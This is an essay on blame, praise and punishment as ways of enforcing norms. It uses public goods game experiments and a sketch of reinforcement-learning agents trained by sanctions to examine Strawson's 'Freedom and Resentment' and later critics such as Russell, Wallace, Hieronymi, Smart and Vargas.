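# Praise, blame and condemnation as enforcement of norms: Strawson's reactive attitudes and artificial agents that learn from sanctions

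## Free riders, norms, sanctions and the reactive attitudes

Praise, blame and condemnation are ordinary responses to behaviour that also help groups enforce norms. Neighbours thank someone who helps clear a shared path and complain about someone who never does, and the prospect of thanks or complaint gives everyone some reason to help. Philosophers disagree about what blame is and what justifies it. Economists and psychologists have measured how people treat free riders, who do not do their share, and computer scientists have built artificial agents that learn from praise and blame.

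Much of the philosophical debate starts from *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture in which the English philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) argued that holding people responsible consists in attitudes such as resentment, indignation, gratitude and guilt, which express a demand for goodwill. Some people who build agents steered by praise and blame cite the lecture as their reason, although Strawson denied in it that praise and blame are merely tools for steering conduct. A small game played for money helps show what the disagreement is about.

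### The public goods game

A public good is something that everyone in a group can enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it. Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, give the example of a park where people hold picnics. Visitors are all better off if everyone carries their rubbish home, but each one saves some effort by leaving it on the grass. A free rider is someone who benefits from a joint effort without contributing to it.

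The public goods game turns this situation into sums. In the version that Pfattheicher and Keller used, four players each receive 20 tokens, worth about five euro cents apiece. The players decide at the same moment, and without knowing who the others are, how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the tokens in the project by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the four. Every contributed token therefore pays 0.4 to each player, including the one who gave it. A player who contributes *g* tokens, in a group that contributes *G* tokens altogether, ends with

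20 − *g* + 0.4 × *G*.

If all four contribute everything, *G* is 80 and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute theirs, *G* is 60. The free rider then ends with 44 (the 20 tokens plus 24 from the project), and the other three end with 24 each. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20.

Giving a token costs the giver 1 and brings back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. Giving all 20 tokens therefore loses 12, whatever the other players do. But each token given returns 1.6 to the group as a whole. Fehr and Gächter (1999) state the general condition in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. If each of *n* players receives *a* for every token in the project, the dilemma exists whenever *a* is less than 1 and *n* times *a* is more than 1. Here *a* is 0.4 and *n* times *a* is 1.6. Players who each do what pays best for themselves finish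 with 20 tokens each, instead of the 32 they would each have if everyone gave everything.

### Punishment, and who pays for it

Some versions of the game let players see what each of the others contributed and respond. In Pfattheicher and Keller's version, a player can pay 1 token to take 3 tokens away from another. This sanction is called costly punishment because the punisher pays to impose it. Economists also call it altruistic punishment, as in the title of Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002).

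Free riding gained 12 tokens, so the others must spend 4 tokens between them to cancel the gain, and more than 4 to make free riding a loss. If each of the three contributors spends 2, the free rider loses 18 and ends with 26, which is 6 fewer than a full contribution would have brought. Each contributor drops from 24 to 22.

| What the players do | The player who keeps 20 | The other players |
|---|---|---|
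| All four contribute everything | (none) | 32 each |
| One keeps everything, three contribute | 44 | 24 each |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 each |
| One keeps everything, three contribute and each spends 2 on punishment | 26 | 22 each |
| One keeps everything, three contribute, but only two of them spend 2 on punishment | 32 | 22, 22 and 24 |

A player who expects the treatment in the fourth row earns more by contributing. In the last row, however, one contributor leaves the punishing to the other two and ends up 2 tokens better off. The free rider's penalty falls to 12, so keeping the tokens earns exactly as much as contributing them. Contributing to the joint effort but leaving others to bear the cost of punishing is called second-order free riding.

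Punishing has the same structure as contributing to the project. If the penalty persuades the free rider to contribute all 20 tokens in the next round, every other member of the free rider's group in that round gains 8, whether or not they helped to punish. In a lasting group, the punisher shares in this gain. Pfattheicher and Keller changed the groups after every round so that no two players met twice, so the gain went entirely to strangers.

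Fehr and Gächter work out what would happen if every player were rational, cared only about money, and knew the same of the others. Punishing comes last and brings the punisher nothing, so nobody would punish. Players would foresee this, so nobody would contribute either. The chance to punish would therefore make no difference to the outcome.

One remedy is to punish people who fail to punish. In one treatment of *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, players who contributed but did not punish had to pay the same fine as those who had contributed nothing. When individuals do the punishing themselves, this remedy makes punishment more expensive because there are more people to punish. The free-rider problem also recurs, because whoever punishes the non-punishers would be better off leaving that to others.

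Real players depart from the selfish prediction, sometimes unexpectedly. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) found in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* that people who would not contribute unless threatened with punishment paid to punish others about as much as willing contributors did. Something other than the tokens they earn must lead people to punish, and emotion is the usual candidate.

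### Norms and sanctions

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that a group upholds by approving of compliance and disapproving of breaches. Taking one's rubbish home is a norm in a park where people thank those who do it and frown at those who don't. If everyone did it out of habit and nobody minded when someone stopped, it would only be a regularity.

A norm doesn't have to be good to meet this definition. Fehr and Gächter mention workers on piece rates who punish colleagues for breaking the group's production quota, a norm their employer might well oppose. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* cites theoretical models in which punishment can sustain any pattern of behavior, including one that leaves the whole group worse off. Showing that blame enforces a norm therefore doesn't show that the norm is worth enforcing.

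A sanction is anything done to someone to show approval or disapproval of their conduct, including praise and thanks as well as frowns and fines. Material sanctions change what a person has, as a fine does, or the loss of 18 tokens in the game. Others consist of approval or disapproval alone. Many real sanctions mix the two. Fehr and Gächter quote an account of British mining communities during the strike of 1984, where people boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate supporters of the "scab union", threw strike breakers out of football teams and choirs, and made them sing by themselves in chapel. The boycott took money from its targets. Being made to sing alone expressed only disapproval, but it probably hurt at least as much.

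A free rider with 44 tokens who receives a furious rebuke still has 44 tokens, so the rebuke would change nothing if tokens were all the free rider cared about. Disapproval can only work on someone who minds it. Strawson took it as a commonplace that people mind a great deal whether others regard them with goodwill, contempt or indifference. Disapproval also tends to burden the person imposing it less than a fine does, although it usually burdens them somewhat. The visitor who speaks to a stranger about litter risks an unpleasant scene, while the other visitors get the cleaner park without that risk.

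### Resentment, indignation and guilt

Suppose the free rider has left with 44 tokens and the three partners have 24 each. One of the partners feels resentment, which is more than regret at being 8 tokens short of 32. A computer fault that wiped out one player's contribution would leave the partner short by the same amount but would give no ground for resentment, because nobody would have shown the partner any disregard.

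An onlooker with no tokens at stake has watched the round and feels indignation, which Strawson describes as "resentment on behalf of another". He adds that people can also be indignant on their own account. He thinks the attitude is moral because people can feel it when their own interests and dignity are not involved.

The free rider may feel guilty on the way home, and so make of himself or herself the same demand that the partner and the onlooker make. Guilt matters in practice for norms because people can feel it even when nobody has caught them. *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order* counts internalized norms, sustained by emotions such as guilt and shame, as the first of three pillars of social order.

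Strawson's term "reactive attitudes" covers emotional responses to the good or ill will that someone's conduct shows, including resentment, indignation and guilt as well as favourable ones such as gratitude. A player may feel grateful to a partner who contributed all their tokens when keeping them would have earned more. This gratitude, like resentment, is a response to what the partner meant by the act as well as to the tokens.

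When Weber and colleagues asked players to rate their anger from 1 to 7, the players reported more anger the further another group member's contribution fell below their own. This fits Strawson's picture, but the ratings do not distinguish anger at a loss from resentment at being treated with disregard.

### Feeling blame, expressing it and punishing

The partner who resents the free rider may feel blame without acting on it, express it by telling him what she thinks of him, or punish him by paying 2 tokens to take 6 of his. Only expressing blame and punishing are sanctions, because a private feeling does nothing to the person it concerns.

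Each can occur without the others. Portmore, in *A Comprehensive Account of Blame*, notes that blame can be heated or calm, expressed or kept private, and directed at the dead as well as the living. Someone who blames a dead ruler cannot be enforcing anything against that ruler. Conversely, a player might deduct tokens without ill feeling, having worked out that a penalty now will raise contributions later, and a traffic warden can issue fines cheerfully. Punishment often does carry a message, however, and Brink and Nelkin (2024) list the idea that punishment expresses blame among several ways philosophers have connected the two.

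Blaming people also differs from judging them to be blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes a criminal who recognizes that a partner's crime is wrong and admires how skilfully the partner carried it out. The criminal makes the judgement but does not seem to blame the partner. Brink and Nelkin point out that people can deserve blame even when blaming them would be a mistake, because it would do more harm than good or because the critic is guilty of the same thing.

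Philosophers disagree about what must be added to the judgement for it to count as blame. Some hold that blame is simply a judgement, for instance that a person has shown ill will. Others hold that it is an emotion, usually one of the reactive attitudes or some form of anger. George Sher, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, objects that people can blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling anything about him today. Sher instead adds to the judgement a desire that the person had not done the bad act. A fourth group identifies blame by its function, such as protesting against a wrong or communicating disapproval, and holds that many different states of mind can serve that function. This view has difficulty explaining private blame, since it is unclear what a person who says nothing is protesting or communicating.

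### Reward in reinforcement learning

Artificial agents can learn from sanctions through reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the act if the reward was higher than usual and less likely if it was lower. The agent need not feel anything on receiving the reward. Such an agent could play the public goods game with its token total as the reward, at first choosing at random between contributing everything and keeping everything. Keeping brings 12 more tokens each time, so over many rounds the agent drifts towards free riding. If the other players regularly take 18 tokens from free riders, contributing becomes the better choice by 6 tokens, and the agent drifts towards contributing. A rebuke has no effect on this agent, because it does not change the token total. The designer can give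 rebukes an effect by counting each one as, say, minus 18 in the reward. The agent will then learn to contribute as it did under the fines, even though nobody takes tokens from it.

### Tools, or something else

For an agent of this kind, blame is only a tool for enforcing a norm. The main views of blame disagree about whether the same is true among people. If praise and blame are only tools, their results justify them, and a group that found a gentler or more reliable way to stop free riding would have good reason to give up blame. But enforcing norms may be only a side effect of praise and blame. A partner's resentment, for example, can lead a free rider to contribute even though the partner was not trying to train anyone. In that case, blame could be a fitting response even where it changes nothing, and a penalty could change conduct without being blame.

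Strawson accepted that moral condemnation is useful for regulating behaviour, but insisted that such practices express people's moral attitudes and are "not merely devices we calculatingly employ for regulative purposes". McGeer (2014) nevertheless reads him as a consequentialist, someone who justifies practices by their effects.

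## Strawson's view that blame expresses a demand for goodwill

*Freedom and Resentment* is a lecture about free will. Philosophers had long argued over whether anyone could deserve praise or blame if determinism were true. Determinism is, roughly, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including every human decision. Strawson said he did not know exactly what the thesis was, but he thought he could settle the argument by looking at what people do when they hold one another responsible. Paul Russell (2011), in *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility*, credits him with turning the debate from the analysis of freedom to the moral emotions.

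### The optimist and the pessimist

Strawson's optimists think that praise, blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they make people behave better, whatever the ultimate causes of their behaviour. Strawson cites a 1948 article by the philosopher P. H. Nowell-Smith as an example of this view. Pessimists think that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame, and blaming and punishing people is unjust.

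Optimists can explain why people don't blame someone who acted under compulsion, through insanity or in ignorance, since blame generally doesn't improve conduct in such cases. When optimists say that blame requires freedom, they mean only that it requires the absence of these conditions and others like them. A free rider who understood the game and chose to keep 20 tokens was free in this sense, even if determinism is true.

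Pessimists answer that the free rider must *really* deserve the blame, and that this requires something more, such as "a genuinely free identification of the will with the act". Optimists can partly accept this by pointing out that people often decide to do things, know what they are doing, and act for the reasons they think they have. All of that is also compatible with determinism.

The pessimist can reasonably ask why freedom of this kind should justify blame. The optimist's only reason so far is that blaming free people works, and the pessimist thinks this is the wrong sort of reason. Suppose that fining a player picked at random raised contributions just as much as fining the free rider. The player picked at random would still have a complaint, and pointing to the higher contributions would not answer it.

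Strawson agrees with the optimist that familiar facts about human life support blame without metaphysics, and with the pessimist that an account based on usefulness alone leaves out "something vital". He proposes that the optimist admit this gap and that the pessimist, in return, stop insisting that only the falsity of determinism could fill it.

### The trodden hand

To find what is missing, Strawson sets aside punishment and public condemnation, which people can carry out with some detachment, and looks at how people feel when they deal with each other directly. In his main example, someone treads on his hand. The pain may be equally sharp whether the person did it by accident while trying to help or out of contempt, but Strawson would feel a kind and degree of resentment at the contempt that he would not feel at the accident. Similarly, a person who gains from someone else's plan has reason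 for gratitude if the planner intended the benefit out of goodwill, but not if it was a side effect, perhaps one the planner regretted.

In these examples the pain or benefit stays the same while the attitude behind it changes. Deliberate rudeness, by contrast, may do no harm except to show contempt, and much of the value of good manners lies in the regard they show. Strawson also explains forgiveness in terms of attitudes. People who ask for it admit that others could properly resent the attitude they showed, and they disown that attitude for the future. To forgive them is to accept this and give up the resentment.

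Strawson concludes that people demand some degree of goodwill or regard from those they deal with. How much they demand depends on the relationship, since friends expect more of each other than strangers do. The demand need not be spoken. "The making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes," he writes, meaning attitudes like indignation. A visitor to a park who would be indignant if a stranger dumped rubbish there already makes a demand of everyone in the park, even if nobody litters.

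On this account, resentment is distinct from any sanction that may follow it. Pamela Hieronymi (2024) observes in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism* that reactive attitudes are not voluntary forms of treatment, and so are poor examples of sanctions or punishment. A player in the public goods game can decide whether to pay to reduce a free rider's earnings, but has little choice about resenting the free rider.

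### Excuses and exemptions

Strawson next divides the pleas that weaken or remove resentment into two groups, which later philosophers call excuses and exemptions.

Excuses such as "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realized", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative" concern the injury. Someone who offers one claims that the injury happened even though the agent showed all the regard that others could ask for. The agent did not know, or lost his balance, or acted reluctantly for a good enough reason. A player who meant to contribute 20 tokens and typed 2 by mistake has an excuse. His partners still receive less, but once they believe his explanation they have nothing to resent. They still regard him as a responsible person, and will resent it if he keeps his tokens on purpose in the next round.

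Exemptions concern the person. Strawson passes quickly over temporary ones, such as "He wasn't himself" and "He has been under very great strain recently". He explains that people normally deal with a man under normal stresses, so they feel less resentment at what he does under abnormal ones. He gives more weight to pleas such as "He's only a child" and "That's purely compulsive behaviour on his part", which present the agent as psychologically abnormal or morally undeveloped. A four-year-old who keeps all the tokens may know well that the others wanted some, so an excuse would be false. Adults still don't resent the child as they would another adult, because they don't yet make the full demand of a child that young.

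The optimist explains both groups of pleas by saying that blame would do no good, but Strawson explains each separately. An excuse shows people that the agent met the demand, while an exemption shows them that the demand was out of place. Strawson's account also better explains cases where blame would be useful but undeserved. Scolding people for accidents might well make them more careful, yet people still accept an accident as an excuse.

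### Participant and objective attitudes

When people accept an exemption, they move towards what Strawson calls the objective attitude. They see the other person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", or perhaps just avoided. The opposite of the objective attitude is the participant attitude, in which people treat someone as a person from whom they can demand goodwill.

The objective attitude can include fear, repulsion, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, anger or the love that two adults feel for each other. Strawson says that if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, you can fight with him but not quarrel, and you can talk or even negotiate with him but only pretend to reason with him. A designer who subtracts 18 from a learning agent's reward for a rebuke, so that the agent will contribute, takes much the same attitude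 to the agent.

People can also take the objective attitude towards normal adults. Strawson calls this a resource that people use as a refuge from "the strains of involvement", as an aid to policy, or out of curiosity. A player who coolly deducts tokens to raise later contributions is using it as an aid to policy. Strawson thinks people cannot keep up the objective attitude for long in ordinary cases.

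The two attitudes can mix. Strawson says parents of young children can't take either in a pure form, because the children are only gradually becoming able to hold reactive attitudes and to be proper targets of them. Scolding a toddler is partly training and partly a real demand, and it becomes more of a demand as the child grows up. Strawson writes that "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances." A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient in the hope of making the suspension unnecessary.

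Taking the objective attitude to someone spares them resentment, but Carla Bagnoli (2021) argues in *The objective stance and the boundary problem* that it also weakens their standing. Whoever adopts it decides alone that the other person is no longer an equal who can answer for what they do. Bagnoli thinks this weakens the person's standing even when there are good reasons for it, and wrongs them when there are not. People may also adopt the attitude for their own ends, for instance to discredit a political opponent. A manager who treats an employee's complaint as a symptom of stress never has to answer it. But Bagnoli does not think the participant attitude is always better, because people who scapegoat others or shame them in public also treat them as responsible, and can do great harm by doing so.

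### On others and on oneself

Resentment expresses a person's demand that others show him or her goodwill. Strawson argues that indignation expresses the same demand on behalf of other people, and that guilt expresses the demand a person makes on himself or herself to show goodwill to others. In Hieronymi's formula, a person *p* reacts in every case to what *p* believes about the quality of *q*'s will towards *r*.

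| Attitude | The demand | Who is who |
|---|---|---|
| Resentment | On others, for oneself | *p* and *r* are the same person |
| Indignation | On others, for others | *p*, *q* and *r* are three different people |
| Guilt | On oneself, for others | *p* and *q* are the same person |

Strawson thinks that the three kinds of attitude are connected in human nature as well as in logic. He imagines someone who resents every slight to himself and feels bound to treat others well, but never feels indignant about what other people do to one another. Such a person would think that only he had a general claim on everyone's regard, and that everyone else had such a claim only on him. Strawson calls this moral solipsism and doubts that it is possible. More generally, he says that anyone who had fully developed one or two of these kinds of attitude, but had no trace of the rest, would be "a moral idiot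 or a saint".

If Strawson is right, a group whose members resent free riders should also contain people who object on behalf of strangers and who feel guilty about free riding themselves. He offers no evidence for this beyond what he expects his readers to recognise. The free riders whom Weber and colleagues studied paid to punish others for keeping tokens, but kept their own when nobody threatened them. This seems awkward for Strawson but doesn't refute him, because he asks only for a trace of each attitude, and people can feel guilty and still keep their tokens.

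### Two replies to determinism

Strawson asks whether the truth of determinism should make people give up the reactive attitudes. It could give them reason to do so by making one of the familiar pleas true of everyone. If everybody always had an excuse, nobody who caused an injury would ever have shown ill will. Strawson says this would result from "the reign of universal goodwill", which determinism does not imply. Determinism also could not exempt everybody as abnormal, because it is contradictory to suppose that everyone is abnormal.

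The remaining possibility is that people who came to believe in determinism would take the objective attitude to everyone, all the time. Strawson grants that this is not self-contradictory, but finds it "practically inconceivable" for human beings as they are. Ordinary relationships involve being open to gratitude, resentment and hurt feelings, so giving up all such attitudes would mean giving up friendship and love between adults as people know them. Strawson does not believe that a general theory could bring anyone to do that.

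His other reply considers why people do suspend their attitudes. They do so because someone lives in a world of delusion, say, or acts from unconscious purposes, or has no moral sense, but never because they believe the person's behaviour has causes of a kind that all behaviour might have. When psychoanalysis succeeds, for example, the patient's conduct makes sense in terms of conscious purposes, and other people go back to treating the patient as responsible. If determinism had been their reason for suspending their attitudes, recovery would make no difference, since healthy behaviour would have causes of the same general kind. Similarly, Strawson says it would be grotesque to think that a child, in growing up, emerges bit by bit from a region where determinism holds into one where it does not.

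A critic may object that this describes what people do, not what it would be rational for them to do. Strawson answers that people can ask whether a particular instance of resentment is justified, but that the whole framework of such attitudes comes with human society and "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He compares the framework to induction, the habit of drawing conclusions about the unobserved from the observed. People can improve their inductive reasoning, but they did not choose to reason that way and could not stop. He adds that if people could choose whether to keep the reactive attitudes, the rational way to decide would be to weigh the gains and losses to human life, whether or not determinism was true.

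### What the optimist leaves out, and what Strawson concedes

The optimist describes blame in terms of policy, treatment and control, which Strawson points out are the terms of the objective attitude. Someone who took them for the whole truth would see every offender as a case to manage, and Strawson shares the pessimist's shock at the idea. He adds that this view could really be recommended only "to the powerful, the authorities".

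The missing element is the reactive attitudes. People who blame a free rider express resentment or indignation, and Strawson thinks that words such as "desert", "guilt" and "justice" lose part of their meaning for anyone who ignores those feelings. Russell (2024), in *Responsibility After 'Morality'*, takes the missing element to be desert above all. On his reading, Strawson wants to keep the pessimist's idea that blame must be deserved but drop the claim that only a special, uncaused kind of freedom could make it deserved.

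Strawson concedes much to the optimist, whose view he says "is the right one" once radically modified. He grants that blame regulates behaviour, and that people may have good reason to change or drop a practice if it turns out not to work as they believed. For Strawson, evidence that public shaming does nothing to reduce free riding would therefore count against public shaming, but not against resenting free riders.

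Strawson also suggests that blame has its effects partly because it is sincere. "Our practices do not merely exploit our natures, they express them," he writes, and he thinks we must remember this to understand how blame works. He does not elaborate, but a friend's rebuke, for example, hurts because it shows that the friend feels less goodwill. The same words would probably hurt less if we knew the friend was reciting them for their effect. Experiments could test this psychological claim, and philosophers who defend blame by its results can accept it.

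### From indignation to punishment

Strawson connects indignation with punishment in a passage that many of his followers would prefer to leave out. People who are indignant with someone feel less goodwill towards that person, at least for a time. They normally want others to be spared suffering if possible, but indignation weakens this wish, so they are prepared to accept that the offender should suffer through punishment. Offenders who feel guilty may also be prepared to accept it as their due, without the resentment they would feel at any other injury.

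Strawson insists that people who blame an offender still regard the offender as a member of the moral community who has broken its demands. The objective attitude would put the offender outside that community. He does not think that people who accept punishment must be furious, or that they must tolerate indiscriminate suffering or procedures they know to be useless.

The philosopher Gary Watson worried that if indignation involves a desire for retribution, anyone who doubts that retribution is ever right must also doubt responsibility. He suggested that people could hold one another responsible without retributive feelings. Burms, Cuypers and De Mesel (2024), in *P.F. Strawson on Punishment and the Hypothesis of Symbolic Retribution*, reply that punishment belongs to Strawson's main argument, because he set out to explain what supports punishment as well as blame. They also say that he ties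 punishment only to moral attitudes such as indignation, which express a demand that a group shares, whereas resentment may express only a personal demand. They count Strawson as a retributivist, someone who justifies punishment by what the offender deserves, but a mild one, since people can accept a punishment with great reluctance.

Burms and his colleagues admit that Strawson never says what would justify making offenders suffer, which is a serious gap. If readiness to accept punishment grows out of indignation, that helps explain why people punish, but it does not show that they are right to. Accepting punishment is also much less than what players do when they spend their own tokens on a penalty. A contributor who is content to see the free rider fined but leaves the other two to pay for it has all the readiness Strawson describes, yet is a second-order free rider. Strawson's account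 therefore explains groups' tolerance of punishment better than individuals' willingness to pay for it.

### Being prone to resentment and resenting someone

Russell has argued since *Strawson's Way of Naturalizing Responsibility* (1992) that Strawson conflates two claims about human nature, that people are prone to reactive attitudes in general and that they will keep having particular instances of them whatever arguments they hear. In *Responsibility, Naturalism, and "The Morality System"* (2013), Russell calls the first claim type-naturalism and the second token-naturalism, and compares the reactive attitudes with love and fear.

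The comparison with fear makes the objection clear. People are naturally prone to fear, and it would be odd to ask them to justify that. But a particular fear, such as fear of a neighbour's dog, may be groundless, and someone who learns that the dog is harmless may stop being afraid. On Russell's understanding, the sceptic about responsibility claims that if determinism is true, every particular instance of blame is groundless. Someone could accept this and still agree with Strawson that people are prone to blame.

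To answer the sceptic from human nature alone, Strawson would need the stronger claim that no argument could ever stop people from feeling particular instances of resentment. Russell doubts this. Strawson's own account of excuses gives some reason to share the doubt, since it relies on people ceasing to feel resentment when they learn they have no ground for it. Strawson could reply that giving up one instance of resentment is far easier than giving up all of them. That is plausible, but it is a guess about psychology.

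Even if nobody could stop blaming people, blame might still be unfair. A judge who could not help favouring tall defendants would still be treating short ones unjustly. Russell says that finding people bound to continue a practice they could see was unjust would be more disturbing than ordinary scepticism. Hieronymi similarly describes the sceptic as holding that if people are stuck with these reactions, they should at least admit that they cannot justify them.

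Strawson's appeal to the gains and losses of human life faces a related problem, because anyone who keeps the reactive attitudes also keeps the rules about when to drop them. The partner who learns that another player typed 2 by mistake cannot keep resenting him on the ground that a life without resentment would be bleak. Russell argues that if determinism exempted everyone, the same would hold in every case. Strawson therefore has to show that determinism does not exempt everyone, which he tried to do by arguing that abnormality cannot be universal. Russell replies that people are exempt because they lack some capacity, not because they are abnormal, and that everyone could lack that capacity without contradiction. He concludes that Strawson needs to say which capacity matters and never does.

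### Wallace on fairness

R. Jay Wallace offered an answer in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). As Russell explains it, Wallace begins from Strawson's idea that to hold someone to a demand is to be susceptible to resentment, indignation or guilt when they violate it. A person counts as susceptible if they either feel the emotion or believe it would be appropriate, so someone can calmly hold a free rider responsible. Wallace then says that people are responsible when it is fair to hold them to the demand.

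Fairness depends on what Wallace calls reflective self-control, the ability to grasp moral reasons and govern one's conduct by them. A small child does not have enough of it, and someone with a severe delusion may have lost it. Most adults have it, and Wallace thinks they would have it even if determinism were true. He can therefore answer the charge that blame may be unfair even if it is unavoidable, by asking in each case whether the person could understand the demand and act on it. Sceptics about desert reply that this ability is not enough, because people do not ultimately control how they come to use it. Still, Wallace specifies the capacity that fairness requires, which Strawson did not do.

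Wallace's theory drops much of Strawson's. It limits the reactive attitudes to those tied to demands, mainly resentment, indignation and guilt. This excludes love, friendship and sympathy, so people could lose the reactive attitudes and still have warm relationships. Wallace thinks some cultures may have relied on other moral feelings, such as shame. If so, Strawson was wrong to present the objective attitude as the only alternative to the reactive attitudes, and to treat them as part of any human society.

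Gratitude also falls outside the group, and Wallace accepts that his account of responsibility deals mainly with wrongdoing. Russell objects that people also respond to good conduct, with gratitude and admiration, and that praise and reward are connected to these feelings much as punishment is to indignation. The objection is especially strong where norms are concerned, because groups uphold norms by thanking people as well as by complaining about their conduct.

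### Hieronymi on what is ordinary

In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), Hieronymi defends Strawson's argument that abnormality cannot be universal. She thinks critics have missed what he meant by a person who lacks the capacity for "ordinary" relationships. She takes "ordinary" to mean statistically ordinary, so people are exempt when they cannot manage the kind of dealings that most people around them can. No condition true of everyone could then exempt anyone, because not everyone can fall short of what is usual.

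Hieronymi (2024) uses drunkenness to illustrate how the demand for goodwill depends on what people are generally able to do. People often make allowances for a drunk friend who shouts, forgets a promise or eats all the food. But if everyone were born with only as much memory and self-control as people now have when fairly drunk, she argues, they would not go through life making allowances for one another. They would expect less, and an outburst that now seems disrespectful would pass as normal. Because the demand would already fit people's abilities, nobody would have reason to suspend it for everyone.

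This reading rests on a view that Hieronymi calls social naturalism. A society can exist only if its members regularly follow some minimal rules, such as those against murder and deceit. As she presents Strawson's picture, a human society has such rules because its members are ready to react with resentment, indignation and guilt when someone breaks them. The particular rules and feelings vary between cultures, and anyone may criticise them. But it is a natural fact that people live together in this way, and she thinks it makes no sense to ask for its justification. She contrasts such a society with one that kept order only by surveillance and sanctions, which she believes Strawson would not have recognised as human.

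This makes sense of Strawson's remark about abnormality, which otherwise looks like a slip. It answers the charge of unfairness less well. The drunkenness example shows how demands would adjust to people's limits, but a sceptic can still ask whether it is fair to make anyone suffer for failing to meet the adjusted demands. Hieronymi answers that this question cannot sensibly be asked about the practice as a whole, but the sceptic disputes this. Russell (2021), in an essay on Hieronymi's 2020 book, finds neither the interpretation nor social naturalism itself convincing.

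Hieronymi also sees a danger in her own reading. If demands follow what is usual, bad treatment seems to stop being disrespectful once it is common enough. In a park where everyone leaves rubbish and nobody minds, nobody demands anything better. She replies that people also have ideals, such as equality or care for nature, and can use them to criticise the demands their society makes. A reformer who reacts with indignation to treatment everyone else accepts will find it exhausting, and others may dismiss, exile or attack them. Reformers who band together are harder to dismiss, and in time their standards may become the usual ones. Hieronymi admits that this places a heavy burden on people who are already disadvantaged, and says she has no answer to that.

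## The view that blame must be justified by its effects, and the case for giving up condemnation

Hieronymi agrees with Strawson that it makes no sense to ask what justifies blame as a whole, but many philosophers do ask. Some think that blame is justified by making people better, and that people should change or drop it if it doesn't. Others think that condemnation rests on a mistake or does too much harm, and that people should replace it with something milder.

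### Schlick and Smart on changing conduct

The optimist in Strawson's lecture represents a theory held by philosophers such as Moritz Schlick, a leader of the Vienna Circle, which wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysical questions. Bonicalzi (2024) explains in *Free Will* that Schlick considered free will a false problem. He thought it came from vague use of words like "freedom" and "determinism" and would disappear once people used them clearly.

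In *Problems of Ethics* (English translation 1939), Schlick treats punishment as a form of education that gives offenders a motive not to repeat the act and other people a motive not to copy it. He takes the question of who is responsible to be the question of whom to punish, which is the person in whom a different motive would have prevented the act. If a robber forces a bank clerk at gunpoint to open the safe, the robber is responsible, because it is the robber's motive that needs changing.

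J. J. C. Smart published the best-known version of the theory in 1961, a year before Strawson's lecture appeared. Jefferson (2019), in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, quotes Smart's comparison of two schoolboys who neglect their work. Tommy is too stupid for any threat or promise to make a difference, while the other boy is lazy and responds to threats. Smart allows that the lazy boy's environment may wholly determine whether he does his homework, but points out that the schoolmaster is part of that environment. So even if determinism is true, it makes sense to blame the lazy boy but not Tommy.

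Smart thought that ordinary condemnation carried a leftover belief in the uncaused freedom that pessimists demand, and he wanted people to give up any emotion that depended on that belief. They could still grade one another's characters, much as they grade talents or looks, and use threats and rewards where these worked.

### Dogs, innocent people and the wrong kind of reason

The philosopher C. A. Campbell pointed out in 1951 that a dog smacked for stealing chops may leave the next ones alone. If responsible agents are simply those whom punishment can influence, the dog is a responsible agent. Jefferson accepts that Smart's theory makes it hard to distinguish holding someone responsible from conditioning an animal.

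The theory also seems to license blaming innocent people. Suppose a schoolmaster can't find out who broke a window, but knows that punishing a boy whom everyone wrongly suspects would stop the other pupils from breaking another. Smart could reply that the boy still isn't *responsible* for the window. That is true on his theory, but it doesn't give the schoolmaster a reason not to punish him. The theory could justify punishing Tommy in the same way, because the sight of his punishment might make the other pupils work harder.

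Another difficulty is that the good that resentment might do is a reason to want to feel it, but has no bearing on whether anyone showed ill will. Strawson's pessimist makes this complaint about the optimist. Similarly, if a millionaire offers someone a thousand pounds to believe that the moon is made of cheese, the money is a reason to want the belief, but it is not evidence about the moon. A woman who resents a friend's lie may learn that her resentment will never change him. This gives her a reason not to express it, but doesn't show that the lie was excusable.

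### Vargas and desert within the practice

Vargas (2013), in *Building Better Beings*, tries to keep the idea that effects justify blame while avoiding these results. For Smart, blame succeeds when it improves conduct, but Vargas wants it to make people sensitive to moral considerations, so that they notice that a promise or another person's need matters and act accordingly. A boy who stops hitting his sister only when an adult is in the room behaves better but is no more sensitive in this sense. Scolding a dog cannot produce this sensitivity either, because it cannot make the dog understand why theft is wrong.

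Vargas also judges the whole practice of praise and blame by its effects, and single acts of blame by the rules of the practice. Similarly, a football referee awards a penalty because a defender handled the ball, and he would be a bad referee if he first considered whether a penalty would make the match more exciting. The people who write the rules may consider that. Within the practice of blame, people can truly say that a free rider deserves resentment, because he understood the game and chose to profit at the others' expense. Caruso and Pereboom (2022), who reject this view, explain in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* that such desert is not basic, because it is justified by the good the practice does.

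The woman who resents a lie is then responding to the lie, as she thinks she is. Her resentment can be appropriate even if it influences nobody, because a practice of such responses may still work well over time. Innocent people are protected if the best rules forbid blaming them. The rules probably would, since people could learn little about right and wrong if the guilty and the innocent were blamed alike.

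If the schoolmaster knows that blaming an innocent boy just this once would do great good, it is still hard to see why he should keep to a rule whose only purpose is to do good. Smart had asked the same question about moral rules in general in 1956, and called it "rule worship" to obey them even when breaking them would do more good. Vargas and Jefferson both point out that someone can justify blame by its effects without justifying everything that way, so principles such as fairness can limit what people do to improve one another. That is reasonable, but then it is fairness that protects the boy, and Smart could have added the same principle to his own theory.

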